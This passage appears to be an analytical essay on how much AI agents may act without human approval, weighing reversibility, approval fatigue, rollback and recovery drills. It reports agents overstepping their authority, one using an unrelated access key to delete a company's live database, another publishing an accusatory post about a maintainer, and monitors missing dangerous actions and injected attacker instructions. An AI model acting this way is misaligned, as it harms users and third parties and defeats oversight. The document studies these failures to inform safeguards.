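That evidence should include a measurement of override latency. Langer and colleagues suggest recording how long it takes to resolve a problem. An organisation could plant a fault without warning its staff and time how long they take to notice it, choose a response and stop the harm. It should then compare the slowest responses with the correction window, since the average is a poor guide to the cases most likely to go wrong.

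In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after automated flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. Boeing had evidence before the crashes that pilots might not respond in time. A US congressional investigation found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the same kind of fault in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds.

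## Can reversibility decide how much an AI agent may do alone?

When people can't count on stopping a system in time, they have to decide beforehand what it may do without them. For an AI agent, this is an autonomy grant, which is permission to take a class of actions without asking first. An office agent might read files, move meetings, update customer records, send emails and pay invoices in a single afternoon. Most users would probably want to approve some of those steps but not all of them.

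People who put reversibility first have a simple rule for deciding which steps need approval.

| Can people undo the action? | What the agent does | Office example |
|---|---|---|
| Easily | Acts freely | Moves an internal meeting |
| With difficulty | Reports the action, or waits before taking it | Changes 200 customer records |
| No | Asks a person first | Sends a signed contract to a customer |

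Reporting and waiting help only if someone is looking. A report helps that person notice a mistake sooner, while waiting before an action gives them a chance to prevent one. For example, if an agent holds each email for ten minutes, its user has ten minutes to cancel a message that nobody could recall once it was sent.

### Singapore's framework

Singapore's guidance for companies includes part of this rule. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which the Infocomm Media Development Authority last updated in June, lists five factors that affect how much harm an agent's mistakes could do. One is whether people can easily reverse the agent's changes. The others are how much error the task can tolerate, whether the agent can access sensitive data, whether it can access outside systems, and what range of actions it can take. The framework lists another five factors that affect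 how likely mistakes are, including how complex the task is and how much the agent plans its own work.

Irreversibility has a larger role in IMDA's advice on human approval. IMDA suggests requiring approval before irreversible actions such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments. It suggests the same for high-stakes actions, for unusual behaviour (such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median) and for anything the user has asked to approve, such as purchases above a certain amount. Under this advice, a reversible action may still need approval. IMDA also recommends enforcing approvals through the surrounding software where possible, since an agent can lose a typed instruction, as Summer Yue's did.

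In one of IMDA's case studies, Dayos, which sells automation software, scored each type of request to its IT help desk on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve, and it doesn't handle the remaining 10%. The more severe categories were also less reversible, so Dayos never had to decide whether severity or reversibility mattered more.

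Dayos put password resets and access requests in the automatic category because it judged that staff can reverse them without lasting damage, which seems too optimistic. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, staff can lock the account again, but they can't get back any files the impostor has copied. A reviewer audits a sample of these actions biweekly, which would probably be too late.

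Companies have considerable freedom to make such choices. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, point out that the EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems, and that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones. They also think the Act's approach to oversight poorly suits systems designed to work with little human involvement.

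### Other grounds for granting autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy by the role it leaves to its user. The five roles, in order of increasing agent autonomy, are operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The paper illustrates them with a research assistant whose model and tools stay the same. An operator plans the research and calls on the agent for help, such as summarising a report. A collaborator divides the work with the agent and can take over the agent's share at any time. A consultant comments while the agent plans and does the work. In IMDA's adaptation of the scheme, an approver signs off only on critical steps, and an observer can audit the agent's actions afterwards but doesn't approve them.

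Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design choice, so designers can require even a very capable agent to ask before it acts. They don't prescribe a level of autonomy for each task, so reversibility could help decide it. The same user could be an observer when the agent moves meetings and an approver when it pays invoices. But they also give a reason for involving people that doesn't depend on whether mistakes can be undone. Someone learning a language needs to practise, so an agent that writes every sentence for them does them little good, even though they could delete its work.

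Another approach is to set approval requirements according to the risk, sensitivity and reversibility of each action, then relax them as the agent proves reliable. In the earlier formula, a good record lowers the estimated error rate, p. But when mistakes are permanent and expensive, the record has to be very long. After 300 payments without a mistake, an organisation can be about 95% confident only that the error rate is below 1%. If each wrong payment permanently loses $10,000, a 1% error rate costs an average of $100 per payment. A reviewer who caught 60% of the errors would save $60 of that, four times the $15 cost of the review in the earlier example. To be equally confident that the error rate is below 0.1%, the organisation would need to see about 3,000 payments without a mistake, and it might have to restart the count if the agent's model changed.

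According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Mitchell and colleagues argued in 2025 that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, because risk grows with autonomy. Like a ban on full autonomy, the reversibility rule would keep people involved wherever an agent can take irreversible actions. However, it would let an agent that takes only reversible actions run unattended for years. That could lead to the entrenchment that Collingridge described, which a ban could prevent.

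### How often agents take irreversible actions

Anthropic studied a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that its customers had built on its Claude models. A tool call is a single action, such as running a program or sending a message. Claude classified each call from its context. Only 0.8% of the calls, about 8,000, appeared irreversible, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way.

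Human involvement is probably lower than 73%, because manual checks found that Claude sometimes identified a person's involvement where there was none. The 0.8% figure for irreversible actions is also uncertain. If Claude wrongly classified 0.4% of the reversible calls as irreversible, half of that figure would be mistakes. Anthropic also couldn't tell real actions from tests. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where an agent may edit files repeatedly, which adds many reversible actions. The data cover one company's customers in late 2025 and early 2026, and people may now use agents for different work.

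Even at 0.8%, many long runs could include an irreversible action. If each call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about 80% of 200-call runs would include at least one irreversible call (1 − 0.992^200 ≈ 0.80).

But the calls aren't independent. A customer service agent may send an email in every run, while a coding agent may edit files all day without sending any. Suppose only one in ten 200-call runs contains irreversible actions, and each of those runs contains 16. The average is still 1.6 per run, or 0.8% of calls, but it could be the same if every run contained one or two. Anthropic had no reliable way to link its customers' calls into runs, so we can't tell from its figures which pattern is closer to the truth.

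Anthropic could follow whole sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work Claude does before it stops.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users still exercise oversight, but now by watching and stepping in instead of approving each action. It opposes rules requiring people to approve every action, though it sells agents and so has an interest in the question. Users' reasons for interrupting only partly support its conclusion. About a third of interruptions were to correct Claude or supply missing technical information, but 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already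 had enough help. An interruption may also come too late to prevent an irreversible action. Claude Code is mainly for programming, where people can test work before they release it, so watching may be less effective elsewhere.

### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve action after action may stop paying attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's requests for permission. As with the police who used VioGén, the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But when the right answer is nearly always yes, people can get used to approving requests without reading them.

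*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) recommends reserving people's attention for actions that are consequential and hard to reverse, that involve high uncertainty, or that affect someone other than the user. If the average agent in Anthropic's sample asked only before irreversible actions, it would make one or two requests in a 200-call run instead of 200. At ten seconds each, approvals would take the user about 16 seconds instead of 33 minutes.

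People who get fewer approval requests don't necessarily review them more carefully. A user who has approved every payment for a month may approve the next one out of habit, even if there is only one a day. IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject requests and how quickly they respond, because very few rejections or very fast answers can be signs of inattention. An employer could also insert an occasional fake request to see whether anyone notices, as airports do by adding fake images of weapons to X-ray scans of bags.

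Outsiders often struggle to find out when an agent asks for approval. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 research papers, technical documents and other public sources on agents. Tool use was clear in 40, but only six clearly showed where a person or a rule could stop the agent, and two showed how to recover from a mistake. The sources weren't a representative sample, and some developers may have safeguards they don't describe.

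To reduce approval fatigue, Anthropic lets a second AI model approve actions. In this mode, Claude Code can read files freely. It can also edit files in the user's project without a check, because programmers keep earlier versions and can review the changes. The second model checks most other actions, including commands and web requests. In Anthropic's tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions by agents working for the company's staff.

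It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to take a dangerous action that its user hadn't authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the second model detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic recommends the mode to people who would otherwise skip approvals, but not as a replacement for careful human review of important systems.

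### Catching a mistake before the irreversible step

A reviewer also needs enough information to recognise a mistake. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested how well AI models could recognise mistakes in a simulation of an online shop's back office. Agents looked up policies and orders, then issued refunds, cancelled orders, sent emails and adjusted stock. Before each irreversible action, a supervising model saw everything the agent had done and what it was about to do. The supervisor could let the action proceed or, once per run, replace it with a different one.

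Five supervisors reviewed the same 87 recorded runs, of which 62 were heading for failure. To measure the effect of an intervention, Canale and Soulis returned the simulation to the moment before the action, substituted the supervisor's choice and let the agent finish the task. They did this five times, did the same with the agent's original action, and compared the success rates. A supervisor therefore got no credit for failures that the agent would have avoided on a second try.

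| Supervisor | Gain in success rate on failing runs (percentage points) | Interventions in 25 runs that would have succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 45.5 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.5 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 35.5 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 32.9 | 8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30.6 | 3 |

The supervisors prevented many failures, and their unnecessary interventions did almost no harm. One of the two best supervisors was a small model that anyone can download, so this kind of supervision may not require the most expensive systems. But even the best supervisor raised the success rate by less than 50 percentage points, and many failures remained.

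An agent can make a mistake long before it takes an irreversible step. Of the 62 failures, 33 came from tasks in which images held some of the information, and in 17 of those the agent never opened an image. Skipping a document is easy to correct at the time, but it can lead to a wrong refund later. A reviewer who sees only the proposed refund may have no reason to reject it.

GPT-6.1 Sol was better at explaining failures than at preventing them. When Canale and Soulis showed it the same failed runs afterwards and told it they had failed, its corrections raised the success rate by 45.2 points, compared with 30.6 points when it supervised. As a supervisor, it tended to step in early and make the agent read something, but the agent could still make the same mistake later. A model that writes good incident reports won't necessarily supervise well.

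The experiment used one simulated workplace and selected failures that the agents tended to repeat, so real gains could be larger or smaller. It also shows that limiting approval to irreversible actions doesn't always prevent fatigue. The runs averaged 17 such actions, so a person who spent a minute on each would spend 17 minutes per run and might soon stop reading the requests.

### Actions the user never authorised

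Knowing that an action is reversible also doesn't tell us whether the user wanted it. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) draws on 44 real cases in which agents went beyond their instructions. In one, an agent that only had permission to consult a programming forum used the user's account to post a reply that revealed sensitive code.

According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), the researchers turned these cases into 286 tasks. They tested four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three kinds of agent software, for a total of 6,864 runs. In 19.2% of the runs, the agent did at least one thing it had no authority to do. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination of model, effort and software to 26.6% for the worst. The researchers based the tasks on situations that had led agents astray before, so the rate in everyday use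 could be quite different.

Agents overstepped slightly more often when the action would do no direct harm to safety or privacy (20.8%) than when it would (17.9%). One such harmless action is adding a reaction to the user's own code submission. The user could remove the reaction in a second, so the reversibility rule would allow it. One unwanted reaction hardly matters, but an agent that does anything it could later undo leaves its user to find and undo whatever they didn't want.

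SmarterArticles also reports that combinations that completed more tasks were no less likely to overstep. A record of completed tasks is therefore a weak reason to give an agent more autonomy, unless it also includes the times the agent overstepped.

Permissions based on an action's consequences have a similar limit. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people supervised an agent through 18 actions. Eleven were needed for the day's goals, and the other seven went beyond those goals. Some of the spending, sending and deleting was necessary and some was not, so a rule that always allowed spending, or always blocked it, would sometimes have been wrong.

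Users' accounts suggest that agents more often fail to ask for approval when they should than ask for it unnecessarily. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) counted 276 cases in which agents took consequential or hard-to-reverse steps without asking, and 81 in which they asked unnecessarily. People may be more likely to report damage than a needless question, so the real difference could be smaller. The paper also counted 498 cases in which agents did things outside their task. Requiring approval for irreversible actions would have prevented only some of these.

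### Harm before anyone undoes the action

Some actions do serious harm before anyone reverses them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a coding agent, built on OpenClaw, that submitted a change to a software project. The maintainer rejected the change because AI had written it. The agent then researched him and published a post accusing him of discrimination. The agent's owner could delete the post, but people who had already read it might still think less of the maintainer.

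As with the patient who went a night without pain relief, supporters of the reversibility rule can reply that the harm was irreversible even though the owner could delete the post. By that standard, the agent should have asked first, but the rule then becomes harder to apply. A program can easily check whether a website lets users delete posts, but someone has to consider who might read the post and how much it could hurt the person it describes.

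Claude Code's second model deals with this problem partly by blocking certain actions whether or not people can reverse them. For example, it blocks an agent from disabling a computer's activity logs. Someone could turn the logs back on in seconds, but there would be no record of what happened while they were off.

The harm can also grow with time. Suppose an agent that runs an online shop mistakenly cuts the price of a $150 item to $50. Anyone can correct the price in a moment, but if the shop sells 30 of the items an hour and honours the orders, it loses $3,000 every hour. If staff check prices hourly, they would limit the loss to about $3,000, but if they check only once a day, it could reach $72,000.

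Reversibility is therefore a good way to find actions an agent might take alone, but the permission also needs to specify the task, the largest change allowed and how soon someone will check it. The shop could let its agent change prices by up to 10% without asking. The same mistake would then cost at most $15 per sale, or $10,800 in a day, so the staff would probably still want to check more than once a day.

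## Can an agent's actions be undone in practice?

A company can safely let an agent take reversible actions alone only if somebody can reverse them when they go wrong. Suppose a travel company's agent changes a customer's record, books a hotel, charges her card and emails her a confirmation, all for the wrong week. The company can restore the record from a saved copy, refund the card and cancel the hotel, perhaps for a fee. But it can't take back the email once she has read it, or undo anything she has already done because of it, such as arranging that week off work.

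*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts agents' actions in much this way. Some change nothing, some can be reversed exactly, some can only be compensated for, and some can be neither reversed nor compensated for. Improving the agent doesn't change an action's class, since a better planner still can't unsend an email. To make actions easier to undo, the company has to change the tools, for example by adding a way to cancel or by leaving irreversible steps until last.

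### How to undo an action

Software usually makes an agent's action reversible by saving the earlier state before the agent acts. The saved copy must include everything the action will change and survive any later failure. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) describes an agent system that kept its recovery records in the same running program as the agent. When the researchers made that program fail, the system lost every affected session.

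Rollback then returns the system to the saved state. It works well for files and databases that the company controls, but it can't undo changes on anyone else's computers. If the travel company rolls its database back to nine o'clock, the hotel still has the booking. Rollback can also cause a new mistake, because the agent may no longer have a record of what it did. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, describes how an agent restarted from a saved point can word its requests slightly differently. An outside service may then treat them as new, and a payment goes out twice. To prevent this, the company needs a separate log of outside actions that rollback doesn't erase.

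For effects outside the company, the usual technique is a compensating action, such as a refund or a cancellation. In the saga pattern, which database researchers described in 1987, each step of a long task has a second step that offsets it. If the task fails, the system runs these second steps in reverse order. The travel company would email a correction first, then refund the card, then cancel the hotel. The customer might still lose a day sorting it out, and some actions cannot be offset.

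*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) automates this. The software logs each action before the agent takes it, then uses details from the log, such as a booking number, to run the matching compensation. If it finds no matching compensation, it treats the action as having had no side effects. This is dangerous because an action with no listed remedy may be one that nobody can undo. *POLAR* (2026) takes the safer approach of looking for a recovery sequence before the agent acts.

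An agent needn't undo all its steps if only some were wrong. Zhai and colleagues' method finds the earliest step that conflicts with what the user now wants and goes back to just before it, keeping everything earlier. In tests with simulated tools, the results were about as good as those from starting again, and the agent discarded about one-fifteenth as much finished work as it would have by starting again.

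Staging can avoid the need to undo changes by having the agent prepare them as a draft that takes effect only when released. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) describes a system that holds file changes in memory until the operation has succeeded and passed an audit. Staging doesn't help with a step whose result depends on someone else's response, such as negotiating a price.

Delaying a deletion gives people time to notice a mistake, as does holding an email before it goes out. A storage service can hide a deleted file for two days before destroying the data. But if the deletion was right, for instance because a customer asked the company to erase her data, the delay keeps the data longer than it should be kept. Ding and colleagues point out that a company cannot honour such a request if the data is in a log nobody can ever alter.

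None of these techniques can make people forget what they have seen. If an agent sends a patient's diagnosis to the wrong person, the clinic can delete the message from every server, but the recipient will still know it. People can sometimes make leaked information useless, as when a company changes a password that its agent has posted online, but a patient can't change a diagnosis.

### The PocketOS deletion

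PocketOS is a small company that makes booking management software for car rental firms. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Jer Crane, describes how a coding agent deleted the company's live database one Friday afternoon. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page gives the date as 24 April 2026.

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. While working on a test version of the software, it found a mismatch in login details and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, the virtual disk that holds a database. It used an access key from an unrelated file. Crane had created the key to manage web addresses, without realising that it also allowed deletion. The hosting company, Railway, carried out the request in nine seconds without asking for confirmation.

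Crane says the backups were deleted too because Railway kept them in the same volume as the data. The latest copy he could restore was three months old. On Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from firms that no longer had their bookings, and he spent the day helping those firms rebuild their records from payments, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

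The data could in fact be recovered. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made the ordinary backups look unavailable, but that the company also keeps disaster backups at another site. He says PocketOS got all its data back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces a message of 27 April in which Crane announced the recovery.

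PocketOS could not reverse the deletion itself, and Railway took about three days to do it. By then Saturday's customers had come and gone. Meanwhile, PocketOS had been running on the old copy, so someone presumably had to merge the recovered data with whatever its customers had entered since.

Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but requests that software sent directly skipped the delay. Railway has since extended it to those requests and to the backups. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes of the loss, so a delay would probably have reduced the incident to a short outage. Delaying the deletion of volumes wouldn't protect against every kind of loss, though. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, the Railway customer docrocket-mad asked for help after a command erased data inside a database but left the volume in place.

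### Sorting tools by how far people can undo them

Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tried to establish in advance which actions an agent could safely take alone. In *Can You Undo It?*, they sorted 536 agent tools, such as commands for editing files or sending messages, into five classes.

| Class | What recovery involves | Suggested rule | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside the agent changes | Act alone | 333 (62.1%) |
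| R1, restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify | 31 (5.8%) |
| R2, compensable | A known further action with an acceptable result and a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget | 18 (3.4%) |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | 39 (7.3%) |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing works, as after disclosure or permanent destruction | Never act alone | 115 (21.5%) |

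An action is restorable only if it meets three conditions. The system must have a full record of the earlier state. Whoever is acting must already be able to restore that state without help. No outsider must have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The PocketOS deletion failed the second condition, because only Railway could restore the disaster backups.

The table counts tools, not how often agents use them, and an agent may read a thousand files for every email it sends. The 21.5% is therefore compatible with Anthropic's finding that only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible.

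The percentages make the classes look more certain than they are. Waghmare and Sufi drafted the classes with AI assistance, and Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools, mostly by approving batches of ratings that an AI had proposed. He rated 148 tools, of which 75 matched the draft, 67 were harder to undo and six were easier. He kept 58 of the 68 ratings in the extreme classes, R0 and R4, but only 17 of the 80 in the three middle classes. Of the 31 tools in the draft's restorable class, only one kept that label.

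Because Sufi was a co-author who saw the AI's suggestions, this doesn't measure the draft's accuracy. Some of the disagreement came from how to treat outside observers, for example when changing a record also sends someone a notification. But a company most needs a reliable answer for the middle classes, since hardly anyone disputes that an agent may read a file or that it can't unsend a letter.

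Waghmare and Sufi also checked when an approval system based on these classes would have interrupted agents in 2,158 recorded test runs. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the system would have asked for approval 1,904 times. A simple rule requiring approval before any change would have led to 1,895 requests, so the classes didn't reduce the burden on users. Requiring approval only before high-severity actions would have led to 1,087 requests.

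The other runs contained hidden instructions from an attacker. In 29 of them, Waghmare and Sufi could identify the action that served the attack. Their system would have asked the user before all 29 of these actions, the simple rule before 18 and the severity rule before nine. Its entire advantage over the simple rule came from treating web visits as a possible way to leak data the agent had already read. All the runs used one older model, and replaying them can't show whether a user would have refused the request.

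### When restoring the old version erases new work

Suppose an agent enters a wrong price in a contract at 9:00, and a colleague adds a delivery clause at 10:00. At 11:00 someone notices the price and restores the copy from 8:59. This corrects the price but also deletes the delivery clause.

Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit, using four small text files.

| Later edit by someone else | Restore the whole old copy | Restore only if nobody has edited since | Merge the versions |
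|---|---|---|---|
| None | Edit undone | Edit undone | Edit undone |
| In another paragraph | Edit undone, later work erased | File left as it is | Edit undone, later work kept |
| On the same line | Edit undone, later work erased | File left as it is | File left as it is |

Merging compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file to separate the agent's change from the colleague's. If both changed the same line, a person has to decide which words to keep.

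They found a similar problem in Git, a program that stores successive versions of code. An undo command that goes back one step removed the agent's latest version cleanly in ordinary cases. But if a colleague had since saved a version, the command removed that version from the history instead of the agent's. If the agent had saved its version while merging two lines of work, undoing it lost the record that a merge was in progress.

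In a database test, the agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table to undo the agent's action also erased that row, yet the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted. A check that only compared the database before and after would have counted this as a perfect recovery.

Recovery also depended on the software. After someone closed a browser tab with an unsaved draft, Chromium and Firefox could restore text from a plain text box, but Safari could not. None of the three restored text from a text box with formatting. Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to test particular claims, so the results don't show how often recovery fails in general. They also made the edits one after another, and simultaneous edits could be harder to undo.

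### What researchers have built so far

Ding and colleagues reviewed 435 works, mostly recent research on agents and their memory. Only 27 included a rollback mechanism of any kind, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. They found no work that reported how often recovery from corrupted data succeeded or what resources it required.

The 27 include three kinds of rollback. Suppose an agent stores the wrong bank details for a supplier, starts an order and pays a stranger. Internal rollback corrects the bank details in the agent's memory. Workflow rollback cancels the unfinished order. External rollback gets the money back. Ding and colleagues say this last kind is the rarest, although it matters most.

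The exact number of works with rollback is uncertain, because two people who independently classified a sample agreed on only 11 of the 19 that either had marked as having it. The survey also covers research more than commercial products, which may have recovery features that no paper describes. Even if several times as many works had rollback, they would still be a small minority.

### How reversible steps can lead to an irreversible result

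A reviewer who checks each of an agent's actions separately can miss that one action removes the means of undoing another. Suppose a company's file system keeps old versions of files for 30 days. On Monday an agent cuts the limit to one day to save space, which anyone can change back. On Tuesday it overwrites the company's price list with wrong figures, which is also reversible, because the system still has the old list. On Wednesday the system deletes the old list on schedule. On Thursday an employee notices the error and sets the limit back to 30 days, but this does not recover the old list.

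Both of the agent's actions would have passed a reversibility test, but together they shortened the time available for corrections from 30 days to one. A company could prevent this by requiring approval for any action that weakens its ability to recover, such as changing backups or how long the system keeps old versions.

*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026), a paper on automated planning, defines reversibility so that whether a plan reverses an action depends on the state in which the agent took it. Some actions have a "uniform" plan that reverses them from every relevant state, while others need a different plan for each state. Git's undo command was not uniform, since it worked after an ordinary save but not during a merge.

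Information can also leak through a series of permitted steps. An agent might copy a salary list into a private folder, then make the folder public to share a brochure. The company can delete the copy and make the folder private again, but someone may already have downloaded the list. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes deciding what an agent may do partly by what it has already done. An agent that has read confidential material could then lose permission to send anything outside the company for the rest of the session.

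Long tasks are harder to undo even when the steps don't interfere with each other. If a task has 20 steps and each has an independent 99% chance of being undone, the chance of undoing all 20 is only about 82%.

### Requiring companies to prove that recovery works

In joint guidance on adopting agents, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and five partner agencies advise putting "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency until methods for testing agents mature (CISA 2026, quoted in TinyFish). A regulator could turn that advice into a rule requiring companies that want an agent to act alone to make its actions reversible where they can, and to prove it with recovery drills.

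In a drill, staff make a realistic mistake in a copy of the system and then try to repair it. If PocketOS had deleted a copy of its database on a Friday afternoon while colleagues kept entering bookings, it would probably have learned that it couldn't restore the backups itself. A company should record how long recovery takes, how much data comes back, whether the newer bookings survive and whose help it needs. Some drills should be unannounced, like the planted faults used to measure override latency.

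The drill results could replace a guess at the recovered share, r, in the earlier formula for prior review. If 18 of 20 drills recover 95% of the loss and the other two recover nothing, r is 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%. That is below the 87.5% threshold in the office example, so a person should still review each action beforehand. Rare failures take many trials to rule out, as with an agent's record of payments. Even after 30 successful drills in a row, a failure rate of almost one in ten would still be plausible.

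A small company may not be able to afford many drills, but its suppliers could do part of the work. Railway, for example, protected all its customers at once when it changed how it handles deletions. Crane wants hosting companies to publish how quickly they will recover data, and a customer could compare those promises with the results of the supplier's own drills.

One objection is that companies would label actions reversible to avoid oversight. The Canadian department that called its decisions reversible without explaining how a claimant would get money back shows that this is a real danger. Honest companies can also mislabel actions by mistake. Waghmare and Sufi had no agent to get approved, and so no such motive, but 30 of their 31 "restorable" labels still changed on review.

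Companies should have to prove that an action can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi's system treats any tool it doesn't recognise as irreversible, and a company can't reclassify an action that discloses information as more reversible. If the software fails to save a copy before an edit, the system no longer classes that edit as restorable. A regulator could adopt the same defaults and have a tool's label expire whenever the tool changes. Someone other than the company should choose which actions to test and when, because the company could pick the easy ones.

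Companies should also be honest with users about what a rollback can undo. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a program that shows, before a rollback, which steps would be restored and which effects would remain. For example, a user who sees that a customer has already received an email knows to call the customer instead of relying on the undo button.

These rules give a company that wants more autonomy for its agent a reason to add a delay or a working backup, which a rule based only on severity would not. Some companies would still falsely label actions as reversible, so the penalty should outweigh what they gain by avoiding oversight. A regulator could make the company pay for the losses and withdraw the agent's permission until the company passes a new drill. Drills inside a company can't test whether a stranger would return a mistaken payment or keep a secret, so actions that only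 a stranger could undo would still need approval first.
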